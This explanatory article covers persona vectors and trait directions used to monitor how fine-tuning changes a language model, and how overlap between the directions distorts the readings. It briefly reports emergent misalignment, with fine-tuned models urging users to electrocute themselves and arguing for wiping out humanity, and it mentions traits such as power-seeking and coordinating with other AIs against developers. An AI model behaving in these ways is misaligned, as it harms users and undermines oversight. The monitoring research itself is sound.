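# Separating overlapping trait directions when measuring what a fine-tune changed

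## Trait directions and how a fine-tuning shift is read from them

A trait direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that represents one character trait, such as sycophancy or dishonesty. Researchers measure how fine-tuning changes a model's character by comparing its activations before and after the extra training and computing how far they moved along each direction in a set. The directions for different traits usually overlap, so movement along one is also measured as movement along others. Several methods correct for this, and all of them start from the same uncorrected measurement, which is calculated from a few averages and inner products.

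### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of numerical weights, which developers set by training it on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller dataset, sometimes only a thousand examples, to teach the model a task or a style. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, and in most of this research it is already a chat assistant.

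Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond the task it targets. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues describe an example in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset is called emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that both the prompt and the harmful content fall outside the training domain. It also requires a real change in behavior, not just a loss of capability, since a less capable model also gives bad answers.

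Training data that doesn't look harmful can still make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to arithmetic word problems. As the training answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

Most studies measure emergent misalignment by having a second model grade answers to open-ended questions and reporting the share graded as misaligned. That share doesn't show what kind of misalignment occurred. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviors separately across eight models and thirteen datasets, and found fine-tunes with nearly the same overall rate but very different behaviors. Generating and grading answers at every stage of training also takes a lot of computation. Trait directions are appealing because they give one number per trait and require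 little computation.

### Extracting a trait direction

As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation. Researchers usually read activations from the residual stream. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer adds its output to its input and passes the sum on. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vector typically has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. Researchers work on the assumption that a trait corresponds, at least roughly, to a straight line through the space of these vectors.

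To find the line for a trait, researchers push the model toward the trait and away from it, and subtract. A good worked case is the study by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, which covers seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it, a system prompt being an instruction placed ahead of the conversation. They paired every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether to put all one's savings into cryptocurrency. They then recorded the activation at the last token of the input, just before the model would begin its answer. That gives 150 activations on each side. With h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ for the two averages, the direction for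 trait j is

d_j = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.

Because both sides use the same questions, the subject matter contributes about equally to the two averages and mostly cancels. Other differences between the two sets of system prompts, such as tone, do not cancel and become part of the direction. Dividing by the length makes d_j a unit vector, so it records the direction of the difference but not its size.

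A direction built as the mean difference between trait-showing and trait-suppressing runs is often called a persona vector. Many studies build it from the model's answers instead of from the input. Moskvoretskii and colleagues have the model write answers under both kinds of prompt, keep those that a judge model scores as coherent and as expressing the intended trait, and average the activations over the answer's tokens. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a similar method with 20 questions and a pass mark of 50 out of 100 on both scores. This filter can reject every answer. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" direction from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by the standard method because the model refused to answer in character. Reading the activations at the last input token avoids this problem, but does not check whether the model would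 have acted on the instruction.

A trait direction also depends on the layer it is taken from. Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer with a steering test: they added each candidate direction to the activations while the model was writing, and a judge model decided whether the trait had become stronger. They used layer 14 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, 16 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 21 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen, layer 14 scored slightly higher, but they chose 16 because more of its steered answers stayed coherent. They used one layer for all of a model's traits, since comparing directions from different layers would mean little. A shared layer should still suit most traits, since Zeng and colleagues found that the best layer for steering was nearly the same for most of the 53 traits they examined.

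A trait direction is an estimate that depends on who wrote the prompts. The standard measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. When Nghiem and colleagues had a language model paraphrase all 70 system prompts and extracted the directions again, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones. The lowest cosine was 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen, which is an angle of about 49 degrees. Two teams that each write their own power-seeking prompts may therefore be measuring noticeably different things.

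### From two models to a trait profile

Once the directions exist, the measurement itself is short. Nghiem and colleagues run 115 fixed prompts through the base model, read the activation at the last input token of each, and average. They do the same with the fine-tuned model. The difference between the two averages is the shift, written δ:

δ = h̄(fine-tuned) − h̄(base).

The raw reading on trait j is the projection of the shift onto that trait's direction, s_j = d_jᵀδ. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D, the full set of readings is s = Dᵀδ, which is the fine-tune's trait profile.

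The 115 prompts cover technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, plus 15 adversarial ones, and none of them mentions a trait. The adversarial group is not quite neutral, because it includes requests that the model simply agree with the user. Neutral prompts also understate how much a fine-tune changed the model overall. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports shifts about three to five times larger on prompts from the fine-tune's own domain. Neutral prompts are still the right ones for measuring emergent misalignment, which concerns changes outside that domain.

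Averaging over prompts is a further simplification. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) keeps a separate shift for each prompt, so the shifts can be compared across prompts. The shifts for training and evaluation prompts had similar directions.

The shift can be small compared with the readings it is calculated from. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies one set of 171 emotion directions to models before and after tuning, over the same 500 neutral dialogues. The readings before and after tuning correlated above 0.99 at all three model sizes. Those directions came from the tuned model, whereas Nghiem and colleagues take theirs from the base model. Either choice works as long as the same directions are used for both models. If each model had its own, the difference between readings would mix changes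 in the model with changes in the directions.

Suppose d_1 and d_2 are arrows of length one on a flat sheet of paper, with d_1 pointing due east and d_2 pointing 60 degrees north of east, so the cosine between them is 0.5. If fine-tuning moved the average activation two units east, projecting that movement perpendicularly onto each arrow's line gives a reading of 2 on the first trait and 1 on the second. The profile is therefore (2, 1), even though all the movement was along d_1. The reading of 1 is leakage, the part of a raw reading that comes from movement along another trait's direction. If d_2 had pointed 120 degrees away from d_1, its reading would have been −1, and the second trait would have appeared to fall.

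The Gram matrix, G = DᵀD, contains the inner products between all pairs of directions. For unit vectors these are the cosines, so in the example G has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Directions at right angles would give zeros off the diagonal. The seven directions of Nghiem and colleagues overlap substantially, with average absolute cosines between 0.24 and 0.42 depending on the model.

A model's activation space has thousands of dimensions, so a profile of seven readings also misses any part of the shift that is perpendicular to all seven trait directions.

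Nghiem and colleagues took these readings during 84 fine-tuning runs, training each of the four models named above on seven datasets with three random seeds per dataset. Three datasets consist of bad advice: harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and subtle professional misinformation. The others are insecure code, a mostly benign mixture that includes some compliance with harmful requests, number sequences with sinister associations, and ordinary school mathematics as a benign control. Each run used 1,000 examples and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Every ten training steps, the researchers took a profile and asked the model 72 open-ended questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers labeled the model dangerous if more than 6% of the gradable answers were misaligned.

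### Units

A raw reading is in the same units as the model's activations, whose typical length varied by a factor of about 80 across the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied. They therefore express each reading as a fraction of the length of the base model's average activation. Every trait reading for a given model is divided by the same length, so the proportions within a profile don't change.

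Other studies use standard deviations. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, fine-tuned a model to give personal advice and divided its reading on each trait by the spread of the base model's readings on that trait. A reading of +2 then means a movement twice as large as the base model's ordinary variation from one reply to the next. This is easier to interpret, but each trait has its own divisor, which can reorder a profile. If the ordinary spread is 4 on the first trait and 0.5 on the second, the raw readings (2, 1) from the sheet-of-paper example become (0.5, 2), and the second trait now shows the larger movement.

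The largest reading in one paper's profile may not be the largest under another paper's convention. Even two profiles in standard deviations may not be comparable, because the standard deviation depends on which texts it was computed from. Kumar and colleagues use the base model's replies for one analysis and human-written replies for another, and point out that the units differ. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues use a within-class standard deviation, the spread among texts of the same class. The relation s = Dᵀδ holds for the raw readings, so anyone starting from a profile in standard deviations has to multiply each reading by its divisor before applying a correction that relies on G.

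### Where in the text to read the shift

At the last token of the prompt, both models have processed the same text and neither has written anything, so any difference between their readings must come from the weights. Reading at this point also takes little compute because no answers have to be generated. Nghiem and colleagues chose it partly to rely less on a model's surface behavior during testing. The reading misses any change that develops only after the model starts answering.

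Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead measure the shift on the model's own answers. Each fine-tuned model answers 50 neutral questions without a system prompt, and they project the activations onto eight persona vectors. This is closer to the behavior of interest, but the models now differ in both the words they wrote and the weights that process those words.

Kumar and colleagues split the total shift into a part due to the changed text and a part due to the changed weights. To measure the text part, they run the fine-tuned model's answers through the unchanged base model and compare the result with the base model reading its own answers. To measure the weight part, they compare the fine-tuned model with the base model on identical answers. The two parts add up exactly to the total. Kumar and colleagues note that the weight part needs some caution, because fine-tuning may also have changed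 how the model encodes information, and the old directions may fit the new model less well.

The choice of which model reads the answers can determine the finding. For one of their fine-tunes, Kumar and colleagues measured the shift along the "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with a chat model's default character. The shift was about −0.06 standard deviations with the frozen reader, which is practically nothing, but about −0.63 when the fine-tuned model read the same answers.

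Even when a study has settled its layer, prompts, units and reader, overlap between trait directions can make its readings ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to imitate human replies to people seeking advice, and the frozen reader gave +2.4 standard deviations on impolite, +2.1 on apathetic, +1.6 on humorous and +1.5 on evil. Without accounting for the overlap, an analyst cannot tell whether the fine-tune changed all four traits or only some of them, with the others registering only because their directions overlap.

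## Why the directions for different traits overlap

Published cosines between trait directions range from about 0 to almost 0.9. Some of this overlap comes from how researchers extract the directions, and some seems to come from how models represent the traits.

The cosine between two unit vectors can be thought of as the share of their squared length that comes from a common component. For example, if that component makes up 40% of each vector's squared length and the remaining parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine is 0.4.

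### Published cosines

The seven traits that Nghiem and colleagues studied fall into two groups. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility point in broadly similar directions. Sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence form the other group, which points away from the first. The groups are labelled "good" and "bad" in the table, although confidence isn't really a bad trait.

| Model | Mean absolute cosine | Largest absolute cosine | Mean among good traits | Mean among bad traits | Mean between groups |
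| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.58 | +0.37 | +0.29 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.64 | +0.38 | +0.21 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.66 | +0.38 | +0.37 | −0.45 |

Some pairs overlap more than any of these. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for both poles of each of the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. The paper calls the directions approximately orthogonal, but the cosine is +0.75 between calm and dependable, −0.71 between calm and careless, +0.64 between outgoing and careless, and +0.60 between nervous and careless.

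*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studied traits that matter for AI risk in Llama 2 7B Chat. The directions for power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs had a cosine of 0.87, while those for wealth-seeking and myopia (a preference for immediate reward) had a cosine of only 0.03.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) extracts directions for 13 traits, including evil, deception and sycophancy. It describes most of the cosines among the 78 pairs as small. Two exceptions are deception and dishonesty, at 0.76, and honesty and dishonesty, at about −0.52. These pairs are useful for calibration because the first are near-synonyms and the second are opposites. The directions for deception and dishonesty are about as similar as those for calm and dependable in the Big Five study, though the comparison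 is rough because *ORBIT* averages its cosines over the whole depth of the model. The cosine for honesty and dishonesty is only about halfway to −1, even though the traits are opposites.

### How a near-zero average can hide strong overlap

A much larger set of directions also overlaps, even though its mean cosine is close to zero. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 385 personality scales from Qwen 2.5 7B. The mean cosine was 0.003, but a single principal component, the axis along which the directions vary most, accounted for 36.6% of their variance.

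Both figures are correct, because each scale has two poles and their order is arbitrary. The direction from bitter to sweet points toward the pleasant end, and the direction from joyful to miserable points away from it, so their cosine should be negative. Reversing either scale would make the cosine positive. Over hundreds of scales, the positive and negative cosines cancel.

The mean cosine can be close to zero even when the directions overlap heavily. Suppose all 385 directions lay on one line, with 193 pointing one way and 192 the other. Every pair would have an absolute cosine of 1, and one component would account for practically all the variance, but the mean cosine would still be −0.003.

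A mean cosine near zero rules out only a component that all the directions share with the same sign. Geng and colleagues confirm that their 385 directions have no large component of this kind, since the average of the directions is only 6.8% as long as a typical one.

To measure overlap regardless of sign, one can square the cosines. The participation ratio does this, and it is one version of effective rank, the number of independent dimensions that a set of directions really covers. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G, meaning the amounts of squared length that the directions have along a set of perpendicular axes. For N unit vectors whose squared cosines average q, this works out to

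N / (1 + (N − 1)q).

The result is N when no directions overlap and 1 when they all lie on one line. Geng and colleagues report 5.16 for their 385 directions. Solving for q gives about 0.19, which means a typical cosine of roughly 0.44, positive or negative. These values are approximate because they did not scale the directions to unit length. The directions overlap about as much as the seven in Gemma.

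### A shared good-or-bad component

A single axis from good to bad could produce most of the pattern in the table. If it did, reversing the directions for the three bad traits should make all the cosines positive. In LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma, the mean cosine after this reversal equals the mean absolute cosine, to the precision of the published figures. Practically every pair in these models therefore follows the good/bad grouping, though Qwen has clear exceptions.

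The same averages show how large the component must be. Adding the four good directions and subtracting the three bad ones gives a single direction. It accounts for at least 50% of the seven directions' total squared length in Gemma, 46% in LLaMA, 43% in Mistral and 30% in Qwen. If the seven directions were at right angles to each other, each would account for 14%.

A longer list of 385 trait scales gives two such axes. The first component separates knowledgeable from ignorant, precise from vague and diligent from lazy. The second, which explains 22% of the variance, separates warm from cold, kind from cruel and forgiving from vengeful. These closely match the intellectual and social axes that psychologists found in people's impressions of one another in 1968. The apparent general goodness in a short list of safety traits may be a blend of the two. Together they explain only 59% of the variance,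 and reaching 90% takes 21 components.

Trait directions may also share a component that reflects how far an answer is from the model's usual behavior. Before steering, Feng and colleagues' model scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable, but 13 for nervous and 3 for careless. Answers that show calm or dependability are close to what the model would write anyway, so both directions point from unusual behavior toward ordinary behavior. The directions for nervous and careless point the opposite way. This alone would predict the signs of three of the four large cosines above. It does not explain why outgoing overlaps with careless, since the model's score for outgoing was 45, near the middle of the scale. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

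### Contrasts that vary two traits at once

Prompts meant to change one trait often change another as well. Let t₁ and t₂ be the changes in activation that two traits produce on their own, and assume that they have equal length and are at right angles. If the prompts for the first trait also raise the second by a fraction r, the extracted direction is proportional to t₁ + r·t₂. Its cosine with t₂ is

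r / √(1 + r²).

With r = 0.5 the cosine is 0.45, even though the model keeps the two traits completely separate. With r = −1, where the prompts lower the second trait as much as they raise the first, the cosine is −0.71.

Something close to the second case occurs in Nghiem and colleagues' prompts. One prompt against power-seeking tells the model to be "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight". The contrast therefore compares a power-seeking model with a corrigible one, and corrigibility is another trait on the list. No cosine in any of the four models is lower than −0.66, so prompts like this could account for much or all of the opposition between the two traits. Similarly, in the Big Five study, a prompt used to suppress the "consistent" trait asks for innovative and novel approaches, which is nearly the definition of the opposite pole, "inventive".

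The choice of contrast may even reverse the sign of the cosine between two directions. Ogasawara and colleagues found a cosine of +0.75 between power-seeking and corrigibility, while Nghiem and colleagues' figures imply a negative cosine in at least three models. The studies used different models, but also very different data. Ogasawara and colleagues took their directions from two-choice questions. In their example, the question is whether an AI would lock out some developers to protect another AI, and "yes" shows the trait. If "yes" usually shows the trait in the power-seeking and corrigibility questions too, both directions would contain a component for agreeing to a proposal, but they did not check for this.

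Of all the trait pairs, Ogasawara and colleagues tried hardest to separate the data for warmth and sycophancy. They had language models write 1,000 sets of five answers, ranging from very cold to very warm. Within each set, the facts, the recommendation and the degree of agreement with the user were supposed to stay the same. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed the answers without being told their intended warmth. In 503 sets, the correct answer contradicted the user's stated belief, and none of the five answers endorsed that belief.

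The warmth and sycophancy directions still overlapped. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some of the data shows both traits, but their check makes this unlikely for the warmth answers. The sycophancy examples remain a possible source, since they came from an existing dataset and had no matching control for warmth. If they are not the source, the overlap must come from style or from the model itself.

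### Sycophancy as a composite

Sycophancy may overlap with other traits because it is partly made up of them. A sycophantic answer is friendly toward the user and careless about the truth. On the two axes from the 385 scales, it would probably lie toward the warm end of one and the imprecise end of the other.

The steering results for warmth and sycophancy are what one would expect if sycophancy contains warmth but not the reverse. Moving the model against the sycophancy direction cut the share of test questions on which it preferred the sycophantic answer from 85% to 46%, and the share on which it preferred the warm answer from 61.5% to 26.5%. Moving the model toward warmth barely changed its preference for sycophantic answers, which was then 84.5%. This evidence is weak, however, because sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise.

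If sycophancy is a composite, which traits its direction overlaps with will depend on which part the prompts emphasize. Prompts about flattery should bring the direction closer to warmth, and prompts about endorsing false statements should bring it closer to dishonesty. A sycophancy direction could then have a positive cosine with a good trait in one study and with a bad trait in another.

### Associations in the training text

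Calm people have a reputation for being reliable, and a model trained on human writing could learn that association. Feng and colleagues attribute the large cosines between their trait directions to such linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes, but they did not examine any training text. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote their contrast prompts from short trait descriptions, so the associations could also have come from the prompts.

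Geng and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared the model with people. Volunteers in an online quiz had given some 77 million ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters on the same scales. For each pair of scales, the researchers calculated how strongly the human ratings correlated across characters and how similar the model's two directions were. Across 73,920 pairs, these two measures had a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was still 0.71 after they left out pairs of traits that people treat as nearly interchangeable, and 0.61 after they removed the first principal component from every direction. The model's associations therefore go well beyond synonyms and a single good-or-bad axis.

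The comparison was not fully independent, because the prompts used the same characters. To elicit cunning, for example, a prompt told the model that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. Each scale used its five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters, and the 385 scales drew on only 877 characters, so many characters appeared on several scales. Two directions that use the same character will both reflect that character's other qualities.

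Geng and colleagues tested how much the names mattered on 220 scales where they could also extract directions from trait words alone. The correlation with human ratings was 0.78 with names and trait words together and 0.64 with trait words alone, so most of the agreement remained without the names. This makes it hard to dismiss the overlap as an accident of extraction. A model that groups kind with forgiving has learned something about how people describe one another, whether the association is a stereotype or an accurate observation.

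### Style of the answers

Trait directions can also overlap because the answers used to extract them have a similar style. Ghasemi and colleagues extracted directions for several styles from Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 14, the casual and empathetic directions had a cosine of +0.46, and the concise and expert directions had a cosine of −0.45. If the answers showing humor are casual and the answers showing kindness are empathetic, the humor and kindness directions will overlap for that reason alone.

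Length is hard to control even when researchers try. In the warmth data, the very warm answer was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of the sets, by 7.7 words on average. A classifier using only seven surface features, such as word count, punctuation and pronouns, distinguished cold, neutral and warm answers with 65.6% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for a classifier using the words themselves and 40% for always guessing the most common class. A warmth direction computed from these answers probably includes a length component, which it would share with the direction for any other trait that makes answers longer.

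### The trait list and the layer

The choice of traits limits how separate their directions can be. The mean absolute cosines in the table imply that the participation ratio of the seven traits is at most 3.4 in Gemma and 5.2 in Qwen, so measuring all seven in Gemma gives less than four traits' worth of independent information.

Near-synonyms add readings but little information. Two trait directions at right angles have a participation ratio of 2. Adding a third with a cosine of 0.76 to one of them, as with dishonesty and deception, raises the ratio only to 2.17. Including both poles of a scale also adds little information. If opposite poles gave exactly opposite directions, the ten Big Five poles would cover at most five dimensions.

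A list from personality psychology avoids obvious duplicates, since psychologists chose the Big Five to capture separate ways in which people differ. A model's directions for these traits can still overlap heavily, as the cosine between calm and dependable shows. A shorter list isn't always safer. If a list includes coordination with other AIs, dropping power-seeking removes their cosine of 0.87 from the Gram matrix, but a fine-tune can still change power-seeking. Most of that change would then appear as a change in coordination, and the profile wouldn't show its source.

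The geometry of the trait directions, including their overlap, also changes with depth. Geng and colleagues found that the relations among traits matched human ratings best at layer 20. In the study by Ghasemi and colleagues, the longest trait vector before scaling was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. The trait with the longest vector also differed between layers. A researcher who wants to correct a trait profile should therefore calculate G at the layer where the readings were taken, rather than use cosines averaged over many layers.

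### Telling artifacts from representation

Better data could remove overlap that comes from mixed prompts, repeated characters or answer length, but not overlap that exists because the model represents two traits with a common component. The difference matters when correcting for overlap, because only the first kind is an error in the directions.

The simplest test is to extract the directions again from new prompts, but it can't reveal a problem that the new prompts share with the old ones. Nghiem and colleagues used paraphrases that had to preserve the behavior each prompt described, so a prompt that contrasted power-seeking with corrigibility would still do so after paraphrasing. Their test can therefore detect effects of wording, but not a contrast that mixes two traits. They also extracted the directions from random subsets of three of the five prompts on each side. The average cosine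 with the directions from all the prompts was 0.94, and the lowest was 0.68, for power-seeking in LLaMA. Power-seeking also had the lowest cosine in the paraphrase test, so its prompts may not all describe the same thing. A stronger test would have separate teams write the prompts for each trait and then compare the resulting Gram matrices.

Better data may also increase the measured overlap. The random errors in two estimated directions are unlikely to point the same way, so they push the measured cosine toward zero. If two versions of the same direction have a cosine of 0.88, as in the paraphrase test, a measured cosine of 0.42 between different traits suggests a true value of about 0.42/0.88, or 0.48. This rough correction assumes that the errors for different traits are unrelated.

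If the contrasts used to find the directions mix two traits, a crossed design can separate them. For warmth and sycophancy, the design has four groups of answers: warm and sycophantic, warm and honest, cold and sycophantic, and cold and honest. The warmth direction is the average difference between warm and cold answers with sycophancy held fixed, and the sycophancy direction is the average difference between sycophantic and honest answers with warmth held fixed. Answer length should be equal across the groups. If the cosine between the two directions falls to about zero, the original overlap was an artifact. If it stays high, the model probably represents the two traits with a common component. The warmth data of Ogasawara and colleagues covers half of this design, because it varies warmth and keeps agreement with the user fixed.

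Steering can show whether the component that two trait directions share produces the behavior a direction is named for. When Feng and colleagues added the nervous vector to the model's activations at strength 2, the model's score for carelessness rose from 3 to 18. Adding the careless vector at strength 1 raised it to 84. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.60, so if their lengths are similar, the nervous vector at strength 2 moves the activations 1.2 times as far along the careless direction as the careless vector does at strength 1. Most of what the two directions share therefore seems to be something other than carelessness, possibly style or distance from the model's usual behavior. A fine-tune that made a model nervous could then produce a large reading on the careless direction with only a small change in how careless the model is.

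## How one movement registers on several traits

The cosines between trait directions determine how much of a movement along one trait leaks into the readings on the others.

### The leakage formula

Suppose the shift is a sum of movements along the trait directions, with a_k as the size of the movement along trait k. In matrix form this is δ = Da. The raw readings are s = Dᵀδ, and substituting for δ gives

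s = DᵀDa = Ga.

For a single trait j, this means

s_j = a_j + Σ_{k≠j} (d_jᵀd_k) a_k.

The first term is trait j's own movement. The sum is the leakage from every other movement, each weighted by its cosine with trait j.

The equation s = Ga holds for every shift, because the part of a shift that is perpendicular to every listed direction adds nothing to any reading. The assumption is that the numbers in a can describe separate changes in separate traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives one reason to think they can. Some fine-tuning methods can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream, and if that vector lies along a trait direction, the fine-tune does the same thing as steering. Steering also has the side effects that the formula predicts. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares 32 axes of word meaning, the cosine between two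 axes strongly predicted the size and sign of the effect that steering along one had on the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a fine-tune moves a model 2 units along deception and not at all along evil, hallucination (stating made-up facts) or sycophancy. Suppose also that the deception direction has cosine similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 with those three. These numbers are invented but within the published range.

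| Trait | Own movement | Cosine with deception | Leakage | Raw reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Evil | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hallucination | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An analyst who saw only the last column might report that the fine-tune made the model deceptive, fairly evil, prone to hallucination and a little sycophantic. The fine-tune didn't move evil, hallucination or sycophancy, so the cosines among those three traits don't affect the readings.

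In this example, the trait with the largest reading is the one that moved. This is always true when exactly one listed trait has moved, because every other reading is the same movement times a cosine smaller than 1. When two traits move, the largest reading can belong to a third. Suppose evil has a cosine of 0.6 with both deception and callousness, which are at right angles to each other, and the fine-tune moves the model 1 unit along each of those two. Deception and callousness both read 1.0, but evil reads 1.2, even though the fine-tune added no separate movement along evil.

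Units can cause the same error even when only one trait has moved, because converting readings to standard deviations can reorder a profile.

Small overlaps also add up when many traits are measured. If ten traits each move by 0.5 and each has a cosine of 0.2 with an eleventh, the eleventh shows a shift of 1.0 even though that trait itself didn't change.

### Movements that cancel

Leakage can also hide a change. If the same movement of 2 units along deception is combined with a movement of −1.2 along evil, the evil reading becomes −1.2 + 0.6 × 2 = 0, and the deception reading falls to 2 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.28. The profile then shows a moderate rise in deception and no change in evil, although the fine-tune made large changes along both directions.

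If two trait directions have a negative cosine, increases in both traits can partly cancel. For example, with a cosine of −0.66, two traits that both moved up by 1 unit would each measure only 0.34.

If no trait direction is a linear combination of the others, movements along the traits can't cancel to make every reading zero, so a profile of exact zeros means none of the listed traits moved. But real readings contain errors, and strong overlap can shrink the readings from a large change until they are hard to distinguish from error. For example, when two trait directions have a cosine of 0.9, movements of +1 and −1 along them give readings of only 0.1 and −0.1.

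### Reading and source

In the worked example, the evil reading of 1.2 is correct because the average activation moved 1.2 units in the evil direction. The analyst can use this raw reading to report how far the model now reads as evil. Finding which movement produced it requires a correction, because the 1.2 units could come from evil itself, from 2 units of deception, or from some mixture of the two.

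Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they interpret brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish patterns from filters in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A pattern describes how strongly a signal appears in each measurement channel, such as an electrode. A filter is a set of weights for combining the channels to recover the signal.

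Their simplest example has two channels. One records the brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The signal's pattern is (1, 0), because it appears only in the first channel. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second channel removes the heartbeat. The filter gives the second channel as much weight as the first, even though that channel contains no brain signal. If an analyst uses the pattern as a filter, the result is the first channel with the heartbeat still in it.

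A persona vector is a pattern, since it is the average difference that a trait makes to the activations. The weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell two classes of activations apart, act as a filter. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares patterns and filters using 150 probes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference between the class averages was almost identical to the pattern calculated by Haufe and colleagues' method, with a median cosine of 0.99. The probe weights were much less similar to the pattern, with median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction representing a feature and the direction for reading it out can be even further apart, to the point of being almost perpendicular.

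A raw reading uses a pattern as a filter. Haufe and colleagues explain that a filter has to amplify the wanted signal and suppress everything else. The pattern amplifies the signal best, but suppressing the rest usually requires turning the filter from the pattern toward a direction perpendicular to the strongest disturbances. For a trait profile, the disturbances include the other traits. Solving for a is equivalent to applying one filter per trait, each perpendicular to all the other trait directions.

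Haufe and colleagues illustrate the choice between a pattern and a filter with two uses of brain recordings. A surgeon who must avoid damaging a brain function needs its pattern, because a filter can put large weights on places unrelated to that function. A brain-computer interface for a paralyzed patient needs a filter, because it has to separate one mental state from other brain activity. An analyst asking which trait moved also needs a filter, even though the question is about origins and sounds more like the surgeon's.

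Raw readings are the better choice for an alarm, because an alarm only has to detect that the model has moved into a region of activations where bad behavior is common, whatever caused the movement. In Kumar and colleagues' study of advice, a randomly chosen contemptuous reply had a higher raw reading on the impolite direction than a randomly chosen other reply about 98% of the time. But the link to behavior needs checking for each trait. The sycophantic direction was barely better than chance, at 57%, at separating replies that firmly challenged the user from replies that didn't.

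Patterns are also more stable. In simulations by Haufe and colleagues, filters varied much more than patterns from one dataset to the next, because a filter also depends on the noise.

The source of a reading matters when someone wants to explain or undo what the training data taught the model. Suppose an engineer in the worked example sees the evil reading of 1.2 and subtracts 1.2 units along the evil direction. The evil reading drops to zero, but the deception reading is still 1.28. This is the cancellation described earlier, in which one unwanted movement hides another. Subtracting 2 units along the deception direction would have brought all four readings to zero.

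### Fine-tunes on false answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues published uncorrected profiles. Their wrong answers covered arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules, with five levels of wrongness in each subject. The researchers measured the shift in Qwen3.6-27B on evil, callousness, sycophancy, dishonesty, manipulativeness, overconfidence, machiavellianism and hallucination. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism showed the largest shifts, which grew as the answers became more wrong.

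Leakage could explain why three traits lead instead of one. Dishonesty and machiavellianism are close in meaning, since a machiavellian person deceives others for advantage. If their directions had a cosine of 0.76, as Ghasemi and colleagues found for deception and dishonesty, a movement of 1 unit along dishonesty alone would add 0.76 to the machiavellianism reading. Leakage might also affect the readings for evil, callousness and manipulativeness. The published shifts are in standard deviations, so the order of the leading traits is weak evidence of which one moved furthest.

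A single movement that grows with wrongness would raise all three readings in proportion, so their rising together is weak evidence for three separate changes. The ratios between readings are more informative. With one movement, or a fixed mixture of several, the ratio of machiavellianism to dishonesty would be the same at every level of wrongness and in every subject. Changing the units of either trait would change that ratio but not whether it stays constant. If the ratio varies by more than the measurement error, at least two movements are involved.

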